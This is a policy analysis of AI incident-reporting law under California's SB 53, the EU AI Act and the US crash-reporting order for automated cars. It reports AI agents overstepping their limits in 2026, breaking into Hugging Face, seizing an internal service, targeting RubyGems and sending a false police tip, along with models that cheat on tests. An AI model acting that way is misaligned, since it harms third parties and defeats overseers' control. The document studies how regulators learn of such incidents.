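SB 53 was meant to collect reports selectively. A California State Assembly committee analysis (2025) describes the reporting system's purpose as tracking "severe or high-risk events". The act's findings also emphasise avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier. Bauer-Kahan said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the thresholds for a report when the act passed, so legislators were preparing for more dangerous models than existed in 2025.

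There is also a practical reason to set a high threshold for reporting. Arnold and Llerena cite an earlier METR report that found AI models routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tests. If every such attempt were reportable, large developers might submit thousands of reports of familiar behaviour, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. New York's office, which hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, could not read them all.

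Newsom's spokesperson defended the act by saying it "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The California report that preceded SB 53 similarly advised starting with a short list of reportable events and widening it later. But a list this short may produce no reports to learn from. Arnold and Llerena point out that if the only reportable incidents involve deaths or enormous losses, the government will learn little that it would not have read in the news. They also argue that a report with four brief parts takes so little work that the law could require many more of them, and reserve its strict conditions for cases where a company must disclose much more.

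The fear of trivial reports is a good argument against a duty to report every odd thing a model does, but a much weaker one for the present threshold. If California had required developers to report each time an agent entered another organisation's systems without permission, the incidents of 2026 would probably have produced dozens of reports, which a small office could handle.

A wider list of events would not help if the law applies to the wrong companies. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that a threshold based on training compute cannot account for AI agents, whose risks depend more on how independently they act, what tools they have and where people use them. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The original developer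 of such a model may never see what others do with it, so Matias and Zhang want reporting duties along the whole supply chain.

They also think that the RAISE Act gives some companies reasons to avoid reporting, and that reports will be unreliable without agreed standards for describing incidents. Lowering the harm threshold would not solve either problem.

### From the breach to the November recommendations

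California's response began within weeks. The table counts days from July 21, when OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| August 10 | Legislative hearing on the breach | 20 |
| August 21 | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 31 |
| September 18 | Newsom orders state agencies to propose changes | 59 |
| November 18 | The state publishes its recommendations | 120 |

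Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had once opposed SB 53, was the first major AI company to ask for changes to the act. It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. The company defined these narrowly, as conduct by a model that could bypass an outside party's security and compromise that party's confidential information.

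That wording would clearly include the Hugging Face breach. It would exclude the July 5 incident, in which OpenAI's agents gained administrator-level control of a shared software service inside the company, because no outside party was involved. It would probably also exclude the false police tip that an Anthropic agent sent in Philadelphia, since sending a tip does not require breaching anyone's security. OpenAI's proposal was therefore better suited to covering the widely known Hugging Face breach than to catching early signs of future incidents.

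Newsom's order was broader. He asked two state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", with the recent hacks as examples, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). He also asked for ways to require outside safety evaluators, independent checks of companies' safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for emergencies. The agencies had until November 16.

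The recommendations came out two days after that deadline. In outline, as the state's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), presents them, they would:

- expand safety incident reporting
- have the state, rather than companies, set baseline safety standards for all AI developers
- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
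- make companies prepare verified ways to contain and shut down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- allow the state to cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

None of this binds developers yet. Newsom's September order instructed state agencies, and the recommendations need legislation. Newsom had already signed two bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, and told agencies to speed up their implementation. Those laws set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, but they do not change what companies must report. Four months after OpenAI's disclosure, California's reporting threshold was still the one legislators wrote in 2025. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on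 legislation after taking office in January. Some safety advocates urged Newsom to call a special session sooner.

The change in policy had other causes besides the incidents. By the time Newsom issued his order, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown. Several of the ideas were also older. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required annual audits and a kill switch. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach, though he has an interest in being proved right. The order's section on incident reporting is easier to trace to the summer's events because it referred to the hacks directly.

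But the evidence came from journalists and voluntary company disclosures, and none of it is known to have come from reports required by SB 53. The breach did strengthen the case for changing the law, but a less cooperative company could legally have told California nothing. The same definition of a critical safety incident takes effect in New York and Illinois on January 1, 2027.

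## The EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Both apply to providers, usually the companies that develop a system or model and offer it under their own name. Providers of high-risk AI systems must report to national authorities, while providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, but only the duty for general-purpose models has had much practical effect so far.

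### Who reports to whom

The high-risk category covers AI used for sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it occurred. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

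For medical devices and some other systems already subject to equivalent reporting duties under EU law, providers use Article 73 to report only breaches of fundamental rights, so reports under the article will omit some injuries. Anyone who wants to compare all injuries involving AI will have to combine several sets of reports.

Article 55(1)(c) applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the act's term for the most powerful ones. Their providers must track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The details are in the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance. Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn’t Break the AI Act* names Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the code's more than twenty signatories. Meta declined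 to sign. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on incidents.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI incident or malfunction is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to their health
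- a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

This is broader than California's definition. It covers discrimination, for example, and property damage far below a billion dollars.

The European Commission announced draft guidance on Article 73 on September 26, 2025, in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). DLA Piper's *European Commission seeks feedback on draft guidance on serious AI incidents* (2025) explains that, under the draft, an AI system causes harm directly if the harm would not have occurred without it, and indirectly if the harm comes through a later step, as when a doctor relies on a faulty AI analysis of a scan and gives the wrong treatment. An indirect link is enough to create a duty to report, according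 to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*.

The draft excludes harm from incorrect or unexpected use of a system. However, it gives unexpected behaviour by the system itself as an example of an incident or malfunction, so an action that nobody asked an agent to take could qualify.

The draft narrows the definition in other places. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that a breach of fundamental rights is reportable only if it interferes with those rights significantly and on a large scale. Recruitment software that discriminates would be an example. But an employer that sees only its own applicants may never realise that individual rejections are part of a large-scale pattern that should be reported. For infrastructure, the draft considers factors such as whether operators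 have to rebuild physical equipment. A power cut that lasted a few hours might not count unless it endangered lives.

Tech Policy Press' *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multiagent AI Incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system causes one event, when some serious risks come from interactions between AI systems. The Hugging Face breach, in which about 700 agents took part, suggests the criticism was reasonable.

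The act required the Commission to issue the guidance by August 2, 2025, so even the draft was almost eight weeks late. A Commission list reproduced in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* showed the guidance as due in 2026. The Commission did not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

### Deadlines and contents

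The table compares the deadlines in Article 73 with those in the Code of Practice.

| Type of harm | High-risk systems (Article 73) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread breach of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days | Not listed |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
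| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

These deadlines are outer limits. Under Article 73, a provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident or, "where applicable", from when the company using the system does. It might therefore start running when a hospital or bank learns of the incident, even if the provider hasn't yet. As in California, no deadline applies until somebody notices the incident.

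The Code calls for much more information than California does. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the evidence, the provider's response and any recommendations the provider has for the authorities. The provider then sends an update every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. By then it must also supply a root cause analysis, including any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. If providers follow these instructions, the AI Office could learn a good deal about why incidents happen from a handful of reports.

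### The delay to the high-risk rules

The European Union's amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to sensitive uses such as recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. The reasons given include late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

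The amendment did not change the date for Article 73, which formally took effect on August 2, 2026. But it postponed other rules, including Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk. Until Article 6 applies, Article 73 probably binds no providers, so the reporting duty would have no practical effect until December 2027.

Even then, the duty will cover only part of the market. The act will generally not apply to high-risk systems put on the market before the new dates unless their design changes significantly. A company can keep selling new copies of an older system under the same exemption. Providers of systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. National regulators will therefore hear mostly about new or redesigned systems at first, while older ones could cause harm that providers don't have to report under Article 73.

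The same law changed who receives some of the reports. A company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will usually have to report incidents to the AI Office, which must pass the information to a national authority. This should make it easier to notice when one model causes problems in several products.

Article 55 did not face the same delay and already applies to general-purpose models released since August 2025. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the article on August 2, 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach.

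### Near misses and models still in testing

A serious incident has to lead to harm, so the definition excludes near misses. If an engineer stopped an AI system just before it shut down a hospital's power supply, the provider would not have to report it. The Code mentions near misses only as supporting data in the report on an incident that did cause harm. For the same reason, OpenAI would probably not have had to report its discovery on July 5 that agents had taken control of an internal software service, regardless of what it revealed about the following days.

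The act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, unless the testing happens in real-world conditions. A model reaches the market when a company first supplies it for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. Arnold and Llerena argue that surprising behaviour is likely to appear first during internal use. The exemption could therefore hide the incidents that a government would most want to know about.

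### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, but that does not prove it was required to. A company may report as a precaution, and under the Commission's approach a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

The main dispute is over the testing exemption. The agents were in an internal test, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the breach mainly to an "internal-only research model". Lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) argue that the exemption puts such testing beyond the act's reach. The act's wording gives them a strong case, since a model that only its developer can use has not obviously been supplied to anyone. The act sometimes counts a company's own use of a system in the EU as "putting into service", but that term covers AI systems,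 not models on their own.

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion about this breach, though they warn that future incidents may not be reportable. The Commission also left room for a wider reading when it told MLex (2026) that a developer's internal use of a model might count as placing it on the market. It said it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the act, replied that this "is not enough for legal certainty". He said the act would need updating if the exemption did cover models that escape.

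Another argument relies on the exception for real-world testing. OpenAI had planned a closed test, but its agents attacked a real company. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told MLex that the act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. But the act treats real-world testing as something a company plans in advance, with a document describing its methods and duration, so an accidental escape fits the exception poorly. On the other hand, a strict reading would mean that a developer had to report an attack by a model released yesterday but not the same attack by a model due for release tomorrow, even though the victim would be no better off.

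Even if the act applied, it is unclear whether the harm was serious enough. Nobody died, and the agents did not disrupt critical infrastructure. The theft of credentials and the access to internal datasets might amount to serious harm to property or a breach of data protection rights, but neither is obvious. The Code is clearer because it lists cyberattacks. If its five-day deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI made the connection, a report was due by July 25.

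According to act legal, the Code's commitments apply throughout a model's life, including before deployment. OpenAI therefore had a good reason to report under the Code even if its duty under the AI Act was doubtful. A developer that had not signed the Code could more easily argue that it had no duty to report to the AI Office.

### RubyGems and the AI Office's requests

OpenAI did not report every incident. On September 11, independent security researchers revealed that in May its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI said the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

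A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). OpenAI had also not reported its agents' takeover of a German-language website. Euractiv suggests that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

The article's headline implies that OpenAI broke the rules, but the article also states that the act does not make clear how serious an incident must be. The RubyGems activity probably caused none of the four harms if OpenAI's account is right, and even if the researchers are right, an unsuccessful attack might still be only a near miss. Either way, the AI Office had no incident report to help it judge between the two accounts, and the public learned about the episode about four months after it happened.

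The AI Office can also request information from companies. MLex reported that by September 7 the Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide, its first regulatory move under the act. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins. According to Constantin's summary of that report, both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Office's requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

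These requests can obtain information that an incident report would miss, such as how a developer contains its unreleased models. Companies that answer incompletely or misleadingly risk a fine, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. But the Office first has to know what to ask about, and in the RubyGems case outside researchers revealed the incident. The Office also has few people to read the answers. The Next Web put the unit responsible for enforcement at 36 staff when its powers began in August.

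The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) adds that in serious cases the Office can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the Office cannot restrict models and can only impose fines. Wilson Sonsini's account is closer to Article 93 of the act, which lists these measures. Scannell's objection still has some practical force, because people may be able to get a model online after its developer withdraws it from the European market.

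### How reports could lead to later rules

The Commission receives information from both reporting channels and can also propose EU laws, so the path from a report to a new rule is shorter than in California.

The quickest option is to issue or revise guidelines. The Commission could use them to explain when a model in testing comes under the act, or what makes a cyberattack serious. However, guidelines do not bind the courts, and even they can be slow to produce, as the unfinished guidance on Article 73 shows.

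The Commission can also adopt delegated acts, which change specified parts of a law without the full legislative process. Parliament and the Council of member states' governments each have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. Under Article 7, the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within areas the list already covers. It must consider whether a use has already caused harm, including harm shown by reports to national authorities. This is the act's most direct link between incident reports and stricter rules. Reports of injuries or discrimination from a use outside the list could bring it under the high-risk requirements. However, Article 73 does not oblige anyone to report incidents from such uses, so the evidence would have to come from complaints, journalists or researchers.

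Another delegated power lets the Commission adjust the criteria for deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risk, and therefore which developers have to report. But the Commission has no delegated power to change the definition of a serious incident, so Parliament and the member states would have to amend the act to make near misses reportable.

They can do so fairly quickly when they agree. The July 2026 law took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. It delayed the high-risk rules and banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The law's preamble cites the widespread use of such systems as a reason for the ban, which took effect on December 2, 2026. Here a stricter rule followed visible harm, but Article 73 reports cannot have supplied the evidence, because the article did not yet apply.

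Under Article 112, the Commission must also consider each year whether to change the high-risk list or the list of banned practices. By August 2, 2028, it must report on whether the high-risk list needs new areas, and by August 2, 2029, it must evaluate the whole act.

The delay to the high-risk rules leaves little time to collect evidence for these reviews. If providers start reporting in December 2027, the Commission will have at most eight months of mandatory reports on sensitive uses before the 2028 deadline, and none on AI in regulated products. For the full evaluation a year later, it will have up to 20 months of reports on sensitive uses and 12 on regulated products, mostly about systems that were new or had recently changed.

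## Automated driving: the US crash-reporting order and what it led to

Since 2021, a Standing General Order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road safety regulator, has required companies that make or run self-driving cars to report crashes. California and the EU did not require anything similar from developers of AI models until years later. Before the order, NHTSA heard about such crashes from news reports, the police or companies that chose to tell it, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

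### Who reports, and which crashes count

The order binds only the companies it names. There were 108 in 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021), and 106 in May 2026. They include carmakers, software firms and robotaxi operators. The order treats two kinds of technology differently:

- **Driver assistance**, or "Level 2", steers and controls speed, but a human driver must watch the road the whole time. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example.
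- **Automated driving**, or "Levels 3 to 5", does all of the driving, at least in some conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are in this group.

For either kind, a crash counts only if the system was in use during the impact or in the 30 seconds before it. A company therefore still has to report a crash if its system handed control back to the driver at the last moment.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the current version, gives companies five days to report a crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user". For automated driving, the same deadline applies if any vehicle needs towing. Companies must report less serious crashes involving automated driving monthly, but don't have to report those involving driver assistance.

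The five days start when the company hears of the crash from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not checked the facts. A company therefore has less room to delay than under SB 53. The penalties are also much larger than California's. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The reporting burden is modest. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each report takes about two hours and that the industry spends 19,208 hours a year on reporting, roughly the work of ten full-time employees.

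### How the amendments changed the count

The original order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and required an update on the tenth day, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS* (2021). The first amendment, in August 2021, made no substantive changes. The second introduced a five-day deadline for some less serious crashes and revised the definition of an "engaged" system, according to Walters and Watkins' *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (2023).

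The third amendment, which took effect on June 16, 2025, ended one-day reports and raised the reporting threshold. The table applies the old and new tests to invented crashes.

| Event | Reportable before June 2025? | Reportable now? |
|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a cyclist | Yes | Yes |
| A robotaxi scrapes a post, causing $400 of damage | Yes | Yes |
| Another car scrapes a stationary robotaxi, causing $400 of damage | Yes | No |
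| A car using driver assistance needs towing, but nobody is hurt and no air bag deploys | Yes | No |
| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus without hitting anything | No | No |

Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 100 crashes a year, and 25 are light scrapes in which another car hit a stationary robotaxi. Under the new test, the company reports 75 crashes, a quarter fewer than before, even though its cars drive the same way.

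NHTSA says that most crashes reportable under earlier versions of the order are still reportable, and that it rarely followed up on the kinds it dropped. Dropping them is sensible if the aim is to find defects, but it makes reports from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. In *Transportation Department Keeps in Place Vital Car Crash Reporting Program*, Consumer Reports objected to dropping driver-assistance crashes that result only in a tow, and argued that the agency should have addressed underreporting instead.

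From June 2025 to the end of the year, NHTSA received reports of 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance, a pace of about 950 and 1,450 a year. In May 2026, the agency forecast 5,425 reports a year for automated driving and 3,704 for driver assistance. It says the driver-assistance forecast is consistent with the reports it has received, but this is hard to reconcile with its count of crashes unless reports rose steeply in early 2026 or many crashes produced several reports each.

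NHTSA asked for comments on the order in 2026, received fourteen and decided to leave it unchanged. The agency refused to add near misses, mileage or independent checks of what companies submit, mostly because of the extra burden. It also said that it wants to hear about a crash while the evidence is fresh, and that checking reports first would delay them. The order remains in force until April 2028, and NHTSA is drafting a proposal to make it a permanent regulation.

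### From crash reports to recalls

NHTSA investigates one company's vehicles for a defect. If NHTSA finds one, or the company admits one, the company recalls the vehicles and fixes them, now often with a software update. A recall binds only that company, so NHTSA has to adopt a federal safety standard to change what every manufacturer must do.

The order was designed for the first of these jobs and has helped with it. NHTSA says that between June 2025 and July 2026, its contact with companies about their reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

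One fairly quick case involved Avride, which tests automated cars in Texas. On May 6, 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation after identifying 16 crashes, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Cars had changed lanes into the path of other vehicles, failed to stop for slow traffic and hit objects partly blocking the lane. A safety monitor was in the driver's seat each time, and only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. NHTSA received Avride's recall of 223 vehicles 106 days after opening the investigation. None of these crashes would have attracted much attention on its own, so this is the kind of pattern a reporting system ought to find.

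#### Tesla

The order played a smaller part in starting the investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA opened it in August 2021, only six weeks after issuing the order, because of 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. The earliest dated from January 2018, so NHTSA must have learned of most or all of them in other ways.

Reports under the order were probably more useful once the investigation had begun. NHTSA's closing summary, published in April 2024, covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside about half, for reasons such as another driver being at fault or insufficient data. Of the remaining 467, 211 were frontal collisions in which an attentive driver would have had time to react. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Autopilot apparently played a role.

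On December 12, 2023, Tesla recalled just over 2 million vehicles, nearly every car it had sold in the United States. The remedy was a software update that added warnings to make drivers pay attention. The recall came 28 months after the investigation opened and almost six years after the first of the 11 crashes. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, partly because cars with the update had kept crashing.

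#### Waymo

Waymo has recalled its software several times as its fleet has grown. The table gives the main recalls.

| Recall | Vehicles | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Two robotaxis hit the same badly towed pickup truck in Phoenix, minutes apart |
| June 2024 | 672 | A robotaxi hit a utility pole in Phoenix |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Robotaxis had hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
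| December 2025 | 3,067 | Robotaxis had passed stopped school buses |
| 2026 | Thousands | Robotaxis had driven through construction zones at speed |

The first three recalls followed collisions, which the order covers. The May 2025 recall came a year after NHTSA opened an investigation into 22 incidents, 17 of them collisions and the rest possible traffic violations.

The school bus problem was different because the cars did not hit anyone. A video of a robotaxi driving around a bus in Atlanta led NHTSA to investigate in October 2025, and the school district in Austin, Texas, supplied about twenty more cases from cameras on its buses. Crash reports would have revealed the problem only after a robotaxi had hit a child. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA was examining whether the recall had fixed the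 problem, after robotaxis reportedly continued to pass stopped buses. The inquiry covers nearly 2,900 vehicles.

Robotaxis can also cause a death without any collision that a company would have to report, for example by blocking an ambulance. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, told companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of robotaxis getting in the way of fire engines and ambulances, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

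### Cruise's incomplete report

On October 2, 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA the next day, within the one-day deadline then in force, but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day update. The most serious failure in the robotaxi's software came after the first impact, so anyone relying on these reports would have thought that the car had braked hard after an accident that another driver had caused.

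California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses robotaxis in the state, said it learned of the dragging only from another government agency. It received the full video on October 13 and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise disputed the department's account of what the company had shown officials. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behave after a collision.

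In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over the reports and to accept closer supervision, which included reporting its mileage to the agency. Two months later it admitted to the Justice Department that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. By the end of the year, General Motors had stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

The fines were small for Cruise, which had raised billions of dollars, and losing its permits hurt it far more. Even so, the duty to report gave prosecutors an offence they could prove without settling who was to blame for the crash. The case also depended on a video and on several agencies that could compare information. Reports under SB 53 are short and confidential, so a similar omission would be harder to catch.

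### Why the counts cannot rank companies

Companies that report crashes to NHTSA do not have to say how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the order is valuable for monitoring incidents but cannot support comparisons between companies without more information. NHTSA agrees and describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" that was not meant to produce scorecards. It can ask for mileage once it starts an investigation.

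A second problem is that some companies learn about more of their crashes than others. A robotaxi sends camera and sensor data to its operator, who normally learns of a crash at once. A privately owned car with driver assistance may send nothing. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the car's manufacturer might hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and might never learn that the system was on. A manufacturer's cars can therefore appear more dangerous if they are well connected, since the manufacturer hears about more of their crashes.

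This probably inflated Tesla's share of the first data NHTSA released, in June 2022, when the company accounted for 273 of the 392 reported driver-assistance crashes. But even Tesla misses many crashes, because it mostly received automatic notice only when an air bag or similar device had fired, according to NHTSA's closing summary on Autopilot. That happens in about 18% of the crashes that US police record.

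The two problems can combine, as in this invented comparison of two fleets.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 90 | 20 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 5 million |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 3 | 4 |
| Share of crashes the company learns about | 90% | 40% |
| Actual crashes | 100 | 50 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 3.3 | 10 |

Fleet A reports more than four times as many crashes as the other fleet, but fewer per mile. The gap in crash rates widens when the calculation includes crashes the companies never learned about. The public data include neither mileage nor the share of crashes that companies learn about.

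The data have other flaws:

- Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the version of the system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of what happened. A redacted description may leave a reader unable to tell which vehicle caused the crash.
- One crash can appear in several reports. NHTSA adds an identifier to link them, but it can fail when details such as the vehicle number are missing.
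- Companies have sometimes filed driver-assistance crashes as automated driving, and the reverse.
- Early reports may be incomplete. Companies must pass on new information they receive but do not have to look for it.

### What mileage adds

Researchers can calculate incident rates for Waymo because it publishes its mileage. Mengesha and colleagues give an example in which incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025, while miles driven grew about 3.3 times. These figures imply that the number of incidents nearly doubled. Comparisons of the two years that use the order's reports also have to account for the higher reporting threshold that applied from June 2025, which would by itself lower the 2025 count.

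Published mileage may not match the crash data. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on insurance pricing, counts 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026 after removing duplicates. San Francisco had 254 of them and Austin had 74, but those counts alone do not show that Austin is safer. Waymo's mileage milestones cover different periods, so the paper estimates the distance at 100 to 130 million miles, which would give a rate of about 5 to 6.5 crashes per million miles.

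The most recent peer-reviewed comparison of automated and human drivers cited by *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's own researchers published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in October 2025. They took the crashes from reports under the order, divided them by Waymo's mileage and compared the resulting rates with those of human drivers in the same cities. They raised the human figures to allow for injury crashes that people never report to the police. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death, 92% fewer that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

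These differences are large enough that a modest error in the human figures would not erase them. But the serious-injury result rests on very few crashes, and 56.7 million miles is too few to measure a death rate, because the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. The study does not cover other companies, most of which have not published comparable mileage.

### California's disengagement reports

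California has a separate system that does include mileage. Since the mid-2010s, companies testing automated cars on the state's roads have filed annual reports on how far they drove and how often a "disengagement" occurred, meaning that the technology failed or the test driver had to take over for safety. Journalists often used miles per disengagement to rank companies.

In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported a lower disengagement rate than Waymo. Baidu had 6 disengagements in about 108,000 miles, or one every 18,000 miles, while Waymo had 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Few people in the industry believed that Baidu had the better cars. A company could improve its figure by testing on quiet roads, and it also decided for itself which takeovers had been necessary for safety. If a test driver grabbed the wheel near a cyclist, one company might run a simulation, conclude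 that the car would have stopped in time and leave the event out, while another might count it.

Critics complained that companies defined "disengagement" to suit themselves. Kyle Vogt, then president of Cruise, argued in early 2020 that the figures did not show whether a car was ready for public use. The measure could also discourage caution, since a driver who took over early might make the company look worse. Tesla mostly stayed out of the reports because it classed its system as driver assistance. In 2025 California proposed replacing disengagement reports with more specific data on system failures and other events.

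A crash is harder to redefine than a disengagement. NHTSA says it defined a crash broadly and objectively, as any physical impact that causes or allegedly causes damage or injury, so that companies would have few judgement calls to make. SB 53's test for deception by a model is closer to a disengagement because it relies on the developer's own judgement.

### Which federal rules followed

More than five years after the order, the United States still has no binding federal standard for how well an automated car must drive. The table lists the main rules that NHTSA has adopted, proposed or started work on.

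| Rule | Status | Connection to the crash reports |
|---|---|---|
| Protection of occupants in cars without driving controls | Adopted in March 2022 | None at the outset; NHTSA proposed it in 2020, before the order |
| Gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tyre labels and brakes in cars without driving controls | Proposed between March and June 2026 | NHTSA's stated aim is to remove barriers to new designs |
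| Performance requirements for automated driving | Work announced in March 2026 | The official summary does not mention them |
| Permanent version of the reporting order | Proposal in preparation | Concerns the reports themselves |

Most of these rules adapt or remove requirements written for human drivers. For example, a car without manual controls has little need for a display showing the driver which gear it is in. The changes may be reasonable, but crash reports did not show that they were needed.

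The performance requirements would be the first to set a standard for the driving itself. Their entry in the Office of Management and Budget's federal regulatory agenda describes tests of "behavioral competencies" and measures for tracking safety. The stated reasons for the rule are that there is no uniform way to assess automated cars and that companies face a patchwork of state laws. The entry classifies the rule as deregulatory.

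Morrison has linked the rulemaking more closely to problems on the roads. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) presents it as a response to mishaps such as those around construction zones and school buses. If so, incidents helped bring about the rule, though NHTSA learned of the school bus cases from a video and a school district, not from crash reports.

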